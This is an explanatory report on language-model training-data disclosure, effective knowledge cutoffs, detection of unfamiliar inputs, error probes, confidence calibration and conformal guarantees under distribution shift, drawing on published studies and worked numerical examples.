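According to Popular AI, OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into broad categories in its California summary, including public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI also says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI's summary uses similarly broad categories. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which Open Future criticizes in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, mentions data from the company's "business operations" and workforce.

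None of these descriptions would show whether the page with Kalai's birthday was in the training data. The page would count as public material, but so would billions of pages that a developer never collected or later filtered out. AB 2013 does not require a searchable list of individual works.

A summary can still help with broader questions. For instance, if it gave the share of text in each language, a Catalan speaker could see whether a model had trained on much Catalan. But most companies in the index disclosed no such breakdown.

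### Searching an open corpus

When a developer publishes the training data itself, anyone can search for a text directly, which avoids the weaknesses of membership inference. AI2 does this for its OLMo models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that also works in the other direction, starting from a model's answer and finding the training documents that share its wording. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, covering every stage of training:

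1. The program finds the passages in the answer that occur word for word in the training data, leaving out any that lie inside a longer match. A passage cannot run past the end of a sentence.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each passage and keeps the passages with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
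4. It merges overlapping passages into a single highlight, and snippets from the same document into a single entry.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and the answer.

The second step favours passages that are long or contain rare tokens. If a passage has four tokens that each make up 1% of the training text, the product of their frequencies is 10⁻⁸. For two tokens that each make up 0.001%, the product is 10⁻¹⁰, so the program ranks the shorter passage higher because its product is lower.

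The tool avoids reading through trillions of tokens for every answer by using an index that sorts every position in the training data by the text that follows it, as a dictionary sorts words. To find the longest match that starts at a given word, it looks up where the answer's text from that word onward would fall in this order. The longest match is always in one of the two neighbouring entries, so a single lookup is enough. On 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, tracing took about 4.5 seconds per answer.

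A match proves that the wording is in the training data. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user could open the matching documents, follow a link to the original web page and judge how reliable it was. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer or as evidence that the answer is correct. The model might have written the same sentence without that document, and a false date copied from a web page would also produce a match.

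The highlights can also mislead. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that merging two overlapping passages can produce one that occurs nowhere in the training data. If one document contains "Adam Kalai was born on" and another, about somebody else, contains "was born on 3 July", the tool could highlight "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July" as a single passage. A user would have to open the documents to discover that neither gives Kalai's birthday.

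The lack of a match doesn't show that a fact is missing, since a document may state it in other words. The same problem arises when matching computer code. In tests for *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming a program's variables broke long matches into short, common fragments, and the true source no longer ranked first.

Matches also tend to lie outside the part of an answer that matters most. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced moral judgments by OLMo-2-32B and found 86% of the matching tokens in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. The decision is presumably also the shortest part, which would explain some of the difference.

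### Stated and effective cutoffs

Most developers state a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model supposedly has no training data. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed that this date can be years off for a particular source. They defined the effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that the model predicts best. To measure it, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023, calculated each model's perplexity on every version, and looked for the month with the lowest average.

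Models trained on the Pile best predicted Wikipedia articles as they stood in March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the dataset. The RedPajamas models had trained on a copy from March 2023, but they best predicted versions from 2019. FalconRW best predicted versions from around January 2020. Its developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but other websites had copied the articles.

Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of training data for the causes and found two. New crawls of the web contain a lot of old text, and the programs that remove duplicates miss copies with small differences. Many old versions of a page can therefore outweigh the current one. They give the example of a user who asks for tax advice from a model whose stated cutoff is 2023 and gets the 2022 rules.

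These models are now old, but the problem persists. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports three different cutoffs for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI stated July 2024, the model gave September 2021 when asked, and its performance on questions about dated events pointed to September 2023. The model declined only 32% of the questions about events after that point, so it often attempted an answer where its knowledge was poor.

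*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a model may also have information from a few months after its stated cutoff, and recommends treating the release date as the only firm limit. The release date is a firm limit only if the developer doesn't later update the weights or add newer information to the system prompt. To judge whether an answer is current, a user would need to know how much of the relevant text came from each period, which a single date doesn't show.

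### The case for secrecy

Developers mainly argue that disclosure would help their competitors. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's lawsuit, which described its datasets as trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. California replied that the law asks only for general descriptions, and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. This is a good defence of the law, but a description too general to help a rival is also unlikely to help a user with a question about one page.

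Wan and colleagues argue that such incentives cannot explain why companies differ so much, and conclude that secrecy is largely a choice. IBM's perfect score on data partly supports their conclusion, but IBM sells mainly to other businesses and may have less to lose from disclosure than a company whose chatbot competes for consumers.

Wan and colleagues note that current copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from disclosing their sources, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. This explains the secrecy but does less to justify it, because authors who cannot see the data may have to sue to find out whether a company used their work. Even a lawsuit may not produce a reliable answer. Meta told a court that it had used nine magazine issues from a 17-year period, a claim the judge called "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave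 Judge Doubtful*.

The privacy argument is stronger. Web text contains personal information, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool could make it easier to find. But a company can answer questions about its data without publishing it. OLMoTrace would work for any model whose developer has the full training data, so a developer could offer a search that reports only whether a given text is present. It could also give auditors access, as IBM does. Users would then have to trust the company or the auditor. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* objects to letting companies decide what the public learns about their systems.

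### Acting on the gaps

Publishing the training data would remove much of the user's uncertainty about the model, but the model's answers would improve only if somebody used the data to change the model or the system around it.

*QuCo-RAG* (2025), for example, uses statistics from the pretraining text to estimate when a model is likely to lack knowledge, and has the system look up information in those cases. If Kalai's name hardly appeared in the text, such a system could search for his birthday before answering. The paper also cites a 2025 finding by Fang and colleagues that letting a model search its own pretraining data improved its performance as much as pretraining with five times the compute would have. The search adds no new text, so the gain suggests that models make poor use of much of their training data.

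A developer can look for gaps in its own data and fill them without publishing anything. Publication also lets outsiders, such as Catalan speakers or specialists in a rare disease, notice omissions that the developer may not have thought to check for. They still depend on the developer to retrain the model, unless they can build a search system around it.

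## What happens to a model's confidence when inputs differ from its training data?

A model's confidence often stays high when its inputs differ from its training data, even if its answers get much worse. The scores that researchers use to measure confidence also usually work less well on questions that differ from the ones they were fitted to. How much less well depends on what has changed and on what the score is based on.

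### New questions and changed answers

The probability of meeting a question x whose right answer is y is the product of two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same. If someone asks a model in Faroese when the Berlin Wall fell, the question may look unlike almost anything in the training text, but the answer is still 1989. In conditional shift, that relationship changes. If a town elects a new mayor after a model's training ends, people still ask "Who is the mayor?" in the same words, but the right answer has changed.

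A program can detect covariate shift from the question alone, since Faroese is visibly unusual, but not conditional shift. A model that gave the old mayor's name with 95% confidence before the election will give the same name with the same confidence afterwards. Detecting the error takes outside information, such as the date of the election and the model's effective cutoff.

Covariate shift does less harm when the training inputs and the new inputs have something in common. A model that has read a lot of Danish and Icelandic can probably make sense of some Faroese. At the opposite extreme, in Young's two-region problem, the training inputs contain no information about the new ones.

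### Unfamiliar compared with what?

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, call an input x out-of-distribution if

p(x) < ε

where p is the distribution that produced the training inputs and ε is a threshold that somebody chooses. The definition is clear enough for a model trained only on BBC news articles. For a model trained on trillions of tokens from the web, it is hard to say what kind of text would fall below the threshold, and a user who cannot see the training data has no means of checking. According to Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, such broad training has blurred the boundary between inputs inside and outside the distribution.

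Researchers therefore usually choose a particular dataset as the standard, such as the data used to fine-tune a model, the questions used to fit a confidence score, or a sample of the requests a company wants its chatbot to handle. Any input from elsewhere counts as out-of-distribution. Shaheen and Mendelson distinguish far shifts, such as from newsgroup posts to film reviews, from near ones, such as from one category of news to another in the same collection.

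A question that is out-of-distribution in this sense may still be familiar to the model. If researchers fit a confidence score to mathematics problems and test it on trivia, every trivia answer may have appeared many times in the model's pretraining data. Most experiments on confidence under shift are of this kind. They test whether a way of measuring confidence transfers to other questions, and provide less evidence about how models behave on inputs that are new to the models.

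### Detection by likelihood

The most obvious way to test whether a text is unfamiliar to a model is to measure how poorly the model predicts it. The usual measure is perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token in nats. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain about each token, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones.

In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested this on a model trained from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. They first removed every English letter and Arabic numeral from the training data. Foreign material was easy to recognize from the model's perplexity, which was 229 on ordinary Classical Chinese prompts, 570 on prompts about modern concepts in classical style, 28,129 on English and 45,377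 on mathematical symbols.

In a larger test with 92 prompts per group, average perplexity was 31 for prompts about real events and 75 for prompts about invented ones. The invented events were harder for the model to predict, but their perplexity was still far below the 229 for ordinary prompts because they used the standard phrases of the dynastic histories. A threshold that caught English and mathematics would have missed all but the strangest invented events. Perplexity depends on how predictable the wording is as well as on whether the content is familiar.

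A likelihood ratio corrects for predictable wording, much as a reference model does in membership inference. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on its customers' requests. A request that mentions an obscure savings product has a loss of 3.0 nats per token in the fine-tuned model and 4.5 in the original. A request for a pancake recipe has losses of 2.6 and 2.5. Fine-tuning lowered the loss on the savings request by 1.5 nats and raised it on the recipe by 0.1, so comparing the two models correctly flags the recipe as outside the bank's business. The fine-tuned model's loss alone would make the recipe look more familiar than the savings request, because the recipe's wording is more predictable.

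Shaheen and Mendelson treat this ratio as the main baseline. Their alternative, which needs no fine-tuned model, uses sparse autoencoders to find the ten most active features in each layer of Gemma 2. It then learns from in-scope texts which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next. Texts with unusual transitions get a high score. In a preliminary test on the model with 2 billion parameters, checking pairs of features in neighbouring layers gave an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.84 for checking each layer alone. On three collections with near shifts, the full method was competitive with the likelihood ratio. On CLINC150, which divides requests into 150 narrow types, it did much worse with the smaller model, apparently because the features were too coarse to distinguish the types.

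### Detection by distance

Other detectors compare a text's internal representation with those of known texts. In a common version, a program averages the hidden states of all the tokens in a text into one list of numbers, z̄. It does the same for the training texts and calculates their mean μ and covariance Σ. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

d² = (z̄ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z̄ − μ)

If each text were represented by a single number, d would be how many standard deviations that number is from the mean. The covariance extends this measure to many numbers that may vary together.

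Averaging a text's token representations can remove the evidence that the text is unfamiliar. Hofmann and colleagues show this with texts of two tokens, each represented by two numbers. In familiar texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In unfamiliar texts, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The familiar tokens are far from the unfamiliar ones, but both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so a distance based on the averages cannot separate them.

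The paper's method, AP-OOD, learns which tokens to emphasize. Each token z gets a weight proportional to exp(β wᵀz), where w is a learned direction and β controls how uneven the weights are. Suppose w is (1, 1) and β is 1. In a familiar text, wᵀz is 2 for one token and −2 for the other, so the weights are 0.982 and 0.018 and the weighted average of wᵀz is 1.93. In an unfamiliar text, wᵀz is 0 for both tokens, so the average is 0. With β = 0, all tokens have equal weight, so both texts average 0 and the method can't tell them apart. The full method uses many such directions and adds up the squared differences from the training texts.

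Hofmann and colleagues tested it on PEGASUS, a summarization model trained on BBC articles, with texts from four other sources as the unfamiliar inputs. They set the threshold so that 95% of BBC articles passed as familiar, and counted how many of the other texts also passed:

| Detector | CNN and Daily Mail articles that passed | Average over the four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance after averaging | 92.2% | 39.7% |
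| Best earlier method (Deep SVDD) | 74.2% | 27.8% |
| AP-OOD | 12.9% | 4.7% |

The perplexity of the model's summaries was a weak detector here too, with an average AUC of 0.64. On CNN and Daily Mail articles the AUC was 0.42, which is worse than guessing. An earlier study found that a summarizer trained on the BBC often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". A stock phrase like that is easy to predict, which may be why a useless summary can have low perplexity.

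The improvement was much smaller for English-to-French translation, where 70.4% of unfamiliar inputs still passed, down from 77.1%. Both test models were specialized and had a known training set. A general chatbot has no such set, so anyone using AP-OOD with one would first have to choose which texts count as familiar.

### An unfamiliar input is not necessarily a mistake

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not reliably detect errors. AP-OOD's score shows whether a text came from the BBC, but it doesn't measure the quality of the summary, and a model can summarize a CNN article well or a BBC article badly.

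Models can also solve problems whose solutions they have never seen. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and computer checks by Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No proof was known when Anthropic trained the model, so Claude cannot have memorized one. A system that refused every problem without a known solution would have refused this one. Alpöge guided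 the approach until near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A single success doesn't show how often models solve new problems, but it does show that they don't always fail.

Lean proofs are unusually easy to check, because Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of the model's confidence. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no such check, and for those, failures on familiar-looking inputs are at least as much of a problem. Examples include the question about the mayor and the paper that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly attributed to Andrej Karpathy.

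For a user who wants to know whether an answer is right, a direct estimate of correctness is therefore more useful than a measure of novelty. Researchers can get such an estimate by training a probe on the model's hidden states or by having the model state its confidence.

### How a probe learns to predict errors

A probe is a small classifier that learns from examples of right and wrong answers:

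1. The model answers a set of questions, and a program saves its hidden states.
2. A person, another model or a matching rule marks each answer as right or wrong.
3. The program turns the hidden states for each answer into one list of numbers f, for example by averaging over the answer's tokens.
4. Training finds weights w and a constant b that make σ(wᵀf + b) high for right answers and low for wrong ones, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

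The language model doesn't change, and scoring a new answer takes hardly any extra computation. A probe can also make its prediction before the model answers. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the hidden states at the question's last token to predict what share of 100 sampled answers would be right. The probe used less computation than generating one token.

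Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Signals to Transfer* that probes trained on only 128 to 256 labelled answers reached most of the achievable accuracy. But those answers come from particular datasets, and the probe may learn signs of error that apply only to those datasets.

### How well probes transfer

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) built ProbeDrift, the most systematic test, to settle conflicting claims. No two of the earlier papers they surveyed used the same combination of out-of-distribution datasets. They trained over 2,000 probes, keeping the number of training examples at 1,800 while making the examples less and less like the test questions.

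Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio. It reflects how quickly the average quality of the remaining answers improves as one discards the answers with the worst scores. A ratio of 1 means that the score discards answers in the ideal order, 0 means that it does no better than a random order, and a negative ratio is worse than random. The best simple probe, which averages the hidden states of a middle layer over the answer, had these ratios:

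| Probe trained on | Llama-3.1-8B, short answers | Gemma-2-9B, short answers | Llama-3.1-8B, long answers | Gemma-2-9B, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, some with the same task | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One other dataset with the same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets with a different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
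| One dataset with a different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| No training: the answer's token probability | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

On short answers, the probe lost between a quarter and four fifths of its value when its training data changed. Using the probability that the model gave to its own answer requires no training data, so the change did not affect this measure, and it outperformed the probe in every setting where the data had changed. On long answers, the probe's performance fell almost to chance, and token probability was not useful even before the change.

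Variety in the training data also seems to matter. In the table, a probe trained on several datasets with a different task did better on short answers than one trained on a single short-answer dataset. A probe trained on a single dataset may rely on quirks, such as answer length, that happen to correlate with errors in that dataset.

Stacey and colleagues tested whether hidden states stop containing information about errors when the inputs change. They found that simple probes still worked well when trained and tested on the same dataset, so the information was present. But the pattern that separated right from wrong answers differed between datasets, so a probe trained on summaries relied on the wrong pattern for trivia questions. For the probe, this is a conditional shift, because similar hidden states go with different labels in different datasets.

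Design choices such as which layer to probe can matter much more when the data is unfamiliar. For Llama's short answers, a probe trained and tested on the same dataset had a ratio of 0.54 on the last layer and 0.63 on the middle layer. Probes trained instead on several datasets with a different task had ratios of −0.14 on the last layer and 0.35 on the middle layer. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have little reason to avoid the last layer, which remains a common choice.

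The results also depend on how researchers score the answers. The ratios in the table rely on AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency. When Stacey and colleagues instead used a language model to judge answers in the short-answer tests on Llama, the middle-layer probe kept 71% of its value after training on several tasks, compared with 56% under AlignScore. Its ratios on long answers rose to between 0.08 and 0.14 under shift. Some of the apparent failure to transfer may come from how the answers were scored.

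They also tried a simple remedy, which gives token probability more weight the farther an answer's hidden states lie from the probe's training data. For Llama's short answers, the combined ratio was 0.66 on the same dataset, 0.61 in the mildest shift and 0.57 in the others, so it never did worse than token probability alone. It did not help with long answers, because token probability contained no useful signal for them. The method also ranks answers within a complete test set, so it would have to change for a chatbot that handles one question at a time.

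### Signals that survive a change of format

Srey and colleagues' results are more favourable to transfer. They compared probes on 19 kinds of internal signal, using seven datasets in three formats: short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. With Qwen3-8B, the AUC for separating right from wrong answers was:

| Signal | Trained on another dataset in the same format | Trained on a different format |
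|---|---|---|
| Attention to the question relative to the answer so far | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Average hidden state | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Last hidden state | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Spread of the hidden states across layers, plus token entropy | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The attention signal was the best signal when the question format stayed the same, but it was close to guessing when the format changed. How much a model attends to the question presumably depends on whether the question includes a long passage or a list of options, so the probe may have learned the format along with the errors. The last signal in the table compresses the model's activity into three numbers, which leaves less room for details of format, and its performance barely dropped when the format changed.

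The compressed signal has not yet been shown to be robust. When Srey and colleagues examined its two measures of spread separately, they found that probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders. A large spread can indicate an error in one dataset and a correct answer in another, so a good average may partly reflect lucky pairings of datasets. The ranking of the signals also changed considerably when they repeated the test with a Gemma model.

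Token probability had an AUC of only 0.57 to 0.58 in this comparison, although it was the strongest score in ProbeDrift's short-answer tests. The two teams calculated it differently and used different kinds of questions, so ProbeDrift's recommendation may not apply to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

For a harder test, Srey and colleagues had models write longer texts about 500 people, places and works, and split the texts into single factual claims. A probe trained on 256 claims from Qwen3-8B's biographies had an AUC of 0.78 on other biographical claims, but averaged only 0.62 on eight other sets covering subjects such as cities, films and inventions. The entropy of the model's token probabilities, which requires no training, had an AUC of 0.67 on the biographies and 0.68 on the rest. Probes trained only on the short benchmark questions, without any labelled claims from these texts,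 still gave some useful signal. They were among the best methods for Qwen, but for Gemma and Llama the scores that needed no training were often as good or better, and on some subjects the probes did about as well as guessing.

### Doubt that a model does not express

Chatbot users see only what the model writes, not its hidden states. Chen and colleagues' Classical Chinese experiment suggests that training on text alone does not teach a model to express uncertainty in its writing.

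The model's perplexity was 2.39 times as high on invented events as on real ones, and 4.24 times as high when a prompt attached an invented action to a real event, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flying. To check whether the model expressed doubt, the researchers sampled 30 to 50 continuations of each question and counted phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of". These phrases appeared less often in answers to unfamiliar questions (3.5%) than in answers to familiar ones (8.3%).

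The explanation is probably a convention of politeness in the historical texts, where officials often begin with "This foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed and confident answer. The model seems to have learned the phrase as a polite opening for familiar kinds of question, but learned no similar pattern for unfamiliar ones.

The evidence is limited because the model has only 318 million parameters and the comparison of 3.5% with 8.3% rests on seven snapshots of a single training run, which are not independent. Chen and colleagues call that result suggestive. The perplexity result is statistically much stronger, but it may partly reflect familiar phrases. "Huo Qubing marched from Longxi" appears 40 times in the training text, while the phrase for a campaign against the Arab Empire never appears. The researchers repeated the tests on four English and three Japanese models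 of up to 1.56 billion parameters. Perplexity was higher for invented history in all the English models but only in the largest Japanese one, and no model's output expressed doubt in a way that tracked its knowledge.

Chatbots have had further training, and some state their confidence much more accurately than others. Yang and colleagues asked three models for the probability that they would answer a question correctly, and compared it with their success rate over 100 attempts. They measured the average squared difference, called the Brier score, so lower is better. On all seven datasets, gpt-oss-20b's estimates were better than random numbers. Qwen3-8B's were sometimes worse. On a version of SimpleQA they scored 0.47, where random numbers would score 0.31.

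Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from stated confidence to observed success, reduced Qwen's score on SimpleQA from 0.47 to 0.03. But this correction was fitted to labelled SimpleQA questions, which the model nearly always gets wrong. If the model's stated confidence is 90% on both easy school mathematics and obscure facts, a correction fitted to the mathematics will barely change the 90%, which will be far too high for the facts.

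### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can instead reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. In CALIBER, which Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, applied to models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, the model states a probability before it starts reasoning and another after it has answered. The reward for each is

1 − (p − t)²

where p is the stated probability and t is a target. For the estimate after the answer, t is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that states 90% earns 0.99 for a right answer and 0.19 for a wrong one. If its true chance of being right is c, its expected reward is highest when p = c, so exaggeration doesn't pay.

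The estimate before reasoning has a different target, t, which is the share of right answers among several attempts at the same question. If the model answers correctly in six of eight attempts, t is 0.75. The model has not produced an answer at that stage, so the estimate can reflect how hard the question is but not whether a particular solution went wrong.

Finlay and colleagues trained only on mathematics problems with numerical answers. They then tested the final estimates on new mathematics problems, on hard science questions (GPQA), on trivia and on SimpleQA's obscure facts. Calibration error is in percentage points:

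| Test | Accuracy, 7B | Error before confidence training, 7B | Error with CALIBER, 7B | AUC with CALIBER, 7B | Error with CALIBER, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78.0% | 20.8 | 2.8 | 0.81 | 2.2 |
| GPQA | 38.2% | 41.9 | 9.3 | 0.59 | 2.5 |
| TriviaQA | 63.0% | 27.6 | 8.2 | 0.81 | 11.1 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% | 72.0 | 29.6 | 0.67 | 39.9 |

Practice at judging mathematics made the models' confidence much more accurate on science and trivia, which is evidence for transfer because the confidence training did not include those subjects. The 30-billion-parameter model's result on GPQA was nearly as good as its result on mathematics.

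The transfer was weakest where users would most need it. On SimpleQA, the smaller model was right about one time in twenty, and its calibration error of 29.6 points is compatible with an average stated confidence of nearly 35%, so a user would still trust far too many answers. On GPQA, its confidence was about right on average but barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.59). Among the larger models, a rival method had a lower calibration error on SimpleQA, 37.4 points, but separated right and wrong answers less well.

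As with probes, good results on familiar questions did not reliably predict results on unfamiliar ones. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the 7-billion-parameter model's error on mathematics fell from 2.8 to 2.4 points, but its error on SimpleQA rose from 29.6 to 52.9 points.

Ordinary fine-tuning can worsen a model's calibration even before it meets unfamiliar inputs. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on science questions and found that calibration error reached its minimum early, then rose while accuracy barely improved. A developer who stops training when accuracy levels off may therefore end up with a more overconfident model than necessary.

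### Learning from agreement

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) describes another approach, which does not require correct answers. The model answers each practice question twice, and a small classifier learns to predict from the model's hidden state whether the two answers agree. Isotonic regression then turns the classifier's output into a probability. After this training, the model answers each new question only once.

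The researchers tested the method under shift on up to nine reasoning models. In one test, they fitted it to mathematics problems in some of eight languages, for instance the Romance ones, and applied it to the rest. In others, they moved between two mathematics datasets or among three sets of factual questions. The average calibration errors, in percentage points, were:

| Shift | Raw token probability | Token probability, recalibrated | Learned from agreement |
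|---|---|---|---|
| Between languages | 13.5 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Between mathematics datasets | 10.1 | 14.0 | 9.5 |
| Between sets of factual questions | 29.0 | 18.0 | 15.7 |

The learned score was the best in all three cases, which is further evidence of transfer. Recalibration made token probability worse when the mathematics problems changed (middle column), so a correction fitted to one dataset may not work on another. Like semantic entropy, the method cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time, such as giving the old mayor's name.

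### Why conformal guarantees lapse

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee that does not depend on how good the model is. The best known is conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. A simple version, for questions with a known list of options, works as follows:

1. Collect n calibration questions with known answers. For each, calculate a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means the model did badly.
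2. Choose an error rate α, and let k be (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. Let q be the k-th smallest score.
4. For a new question, return every answer whose score would be at most q.

With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.95, the set for a new question contains every answer the model gives at least a 5% probability.

The guarantee assumes that the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, so that all 100 are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the right answer if that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. This reasoning applies to any model, though a bad one needs larger sets.

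If the new question comes from a different source, its score no longer has an equal chance of every rank, so the argument for the coverage guarantee fails. Suppose that 30% of a chatbot's questions are now in Faroese, and that the prediction sets contain the right answer for only 40% of those. Overall coverage falls to 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%, although the stated coverage is still 90%. If the old and new distributions of questions and answers differ by d in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event, the guarantee shrinks from 1 − α to 1 − α − d, so a user who doesn't know d has no guarantee to rely on.

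Conditional shift can be worse, because the model's scores look the same as before. If the model gives the old mayor a probability of 97% and the new one 1%, the prediction set contains only the old mayor, which looks like certainty.

Other guarantees depend on the same kind of assumption. Zollo and colleagues prove that their recalibrated probabilities approach the true rate of agreement as the number of practice questions grows, but they note that the proof does not hold if the data shift between practice and use. Their method still worked fairly well after such shifts in experiments on particular datasets, but those results do not guarantee that it will work on others.

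When only the questions have changed, a developer can restore the conformal guarantee by weighting each calibration question by its probability in the new distribution divided by its probability in the old one. This requires knowing that ratio, and no weight can help if the calibration set contains no Faroese. Reweighting also doesn't help with the mayor, because the questions are as common as before, so the developer would need calibration answers collected after the election.

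## Which uncertainty can be reduced, by whom and how?

A developer can reduce a language model's uncertainty by training it on better data, and a user can reduce it for a single answer by adding information to the prompt. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, give a formula for the effect of added information. If x is the question, Y the answer and C the added context, such as a clarification, a document or the result of a search, then

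uncertainty that C removes = H(Y | x) − average of H(Y | x, C)

The average weights each possible context by its probability. This difference is the expected information gain. It has the same form as the epistemic term in the entropy formula, with the context in place of the parameters.

Suppose a model gives four possible answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 1.85 bits. A search reveals the answer 80% of the time and otherwise finds nothing, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. On average, 0.2 × 1.85 = 0.37 bits remain after the search, so its expected information gain is 1.48 bits.

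On this view, as with Young's three classes, epistemic uncertainty is whatever the available means can remove, and the rest is "effectively" aleatoric. For a chatbot without a search tool, all 1.85 bits may be effectively aleatoric. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore object to an earlier method that labels ambiguity as aleatoric even though its inventors proposed to reduce the ambiguity by asking the user. Walha and colleagues' later method also labels ambiguity as aleatoric.

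The gain from several contexts together is not simply the sum of their separate gains. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add the gains in a simplified case where the contexts are independent, but independence is not enough to justify this. Suppose one web page says that a cousin's birthday falls exactly 100 days after Adam Kalai's, and another gives the cousin's birthday. Either page alone leaves all 8.51 bits of uncertainty about Kalai's birthday, but the two together remove it. A system that evaluates each search separately would assign no value to finding either page.

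The formula also relies on the model's own probabilities, which a false document can distort. Suppose the right answer is the one with a probability of 0.4, and a false document causes the model to assign 0.9 to a wrong answer and 0.1 to the right one. The entropy falls from 1.85 to 0.47 bits, even though the right answer is now a quarter as probable as it was.

### Better pretraining data

More pretraining text helps only if it contains what is missing. Another general crawl may add little about obscure people, because Kandpal and colleagues found that facts rare in one web dataset tend to be rare in others. A developer who wanted a model to know more birthdays would do better to add a register of them. It should repeat each birthday in varied sentences, because models forgot facts in Chang and colleagues' study and could fail to retrieve them in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

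Pretraining text can't cover events that happen after training, but a developer can use pretraining to teach a model to look things up. *Search From the Start*, a 2026 paper on search-native pretraining, tests this with a 400-million-parameter model. With search, the model correctly answered 21.8% of 500 questions in FreshQA, a test that includes questions about changing facts. Without search it answered 6.0%, and an ordinary model of the same size answered 5.8%. The gain was largest for facts that never change (34.6% against 9.0%) and small for facts that change fast (9.1% against 6.1%). The result shows that the approach can work, but it doesn't show how much the approach would add to a commercial model, because the model tested is tiny by current standards.

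### Fine-tuning on new facts

Fine-tuning is a much cheaper way to add facts, but in 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on unfamiliar facts gave wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect and found ways to reduce it.

They sorted questions into those that a model with 1.5 billion parameters always answered correctly and those it never did, whatever examples they put in the prompt. They fine-tuned it on 8,000 questions of each kind, with the right answers, and tested it on other questions that it had always answered correctly. Accuracy on these first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts:

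| Fine-tuning method | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Ordinary, without the new facts | – | 95.8% |
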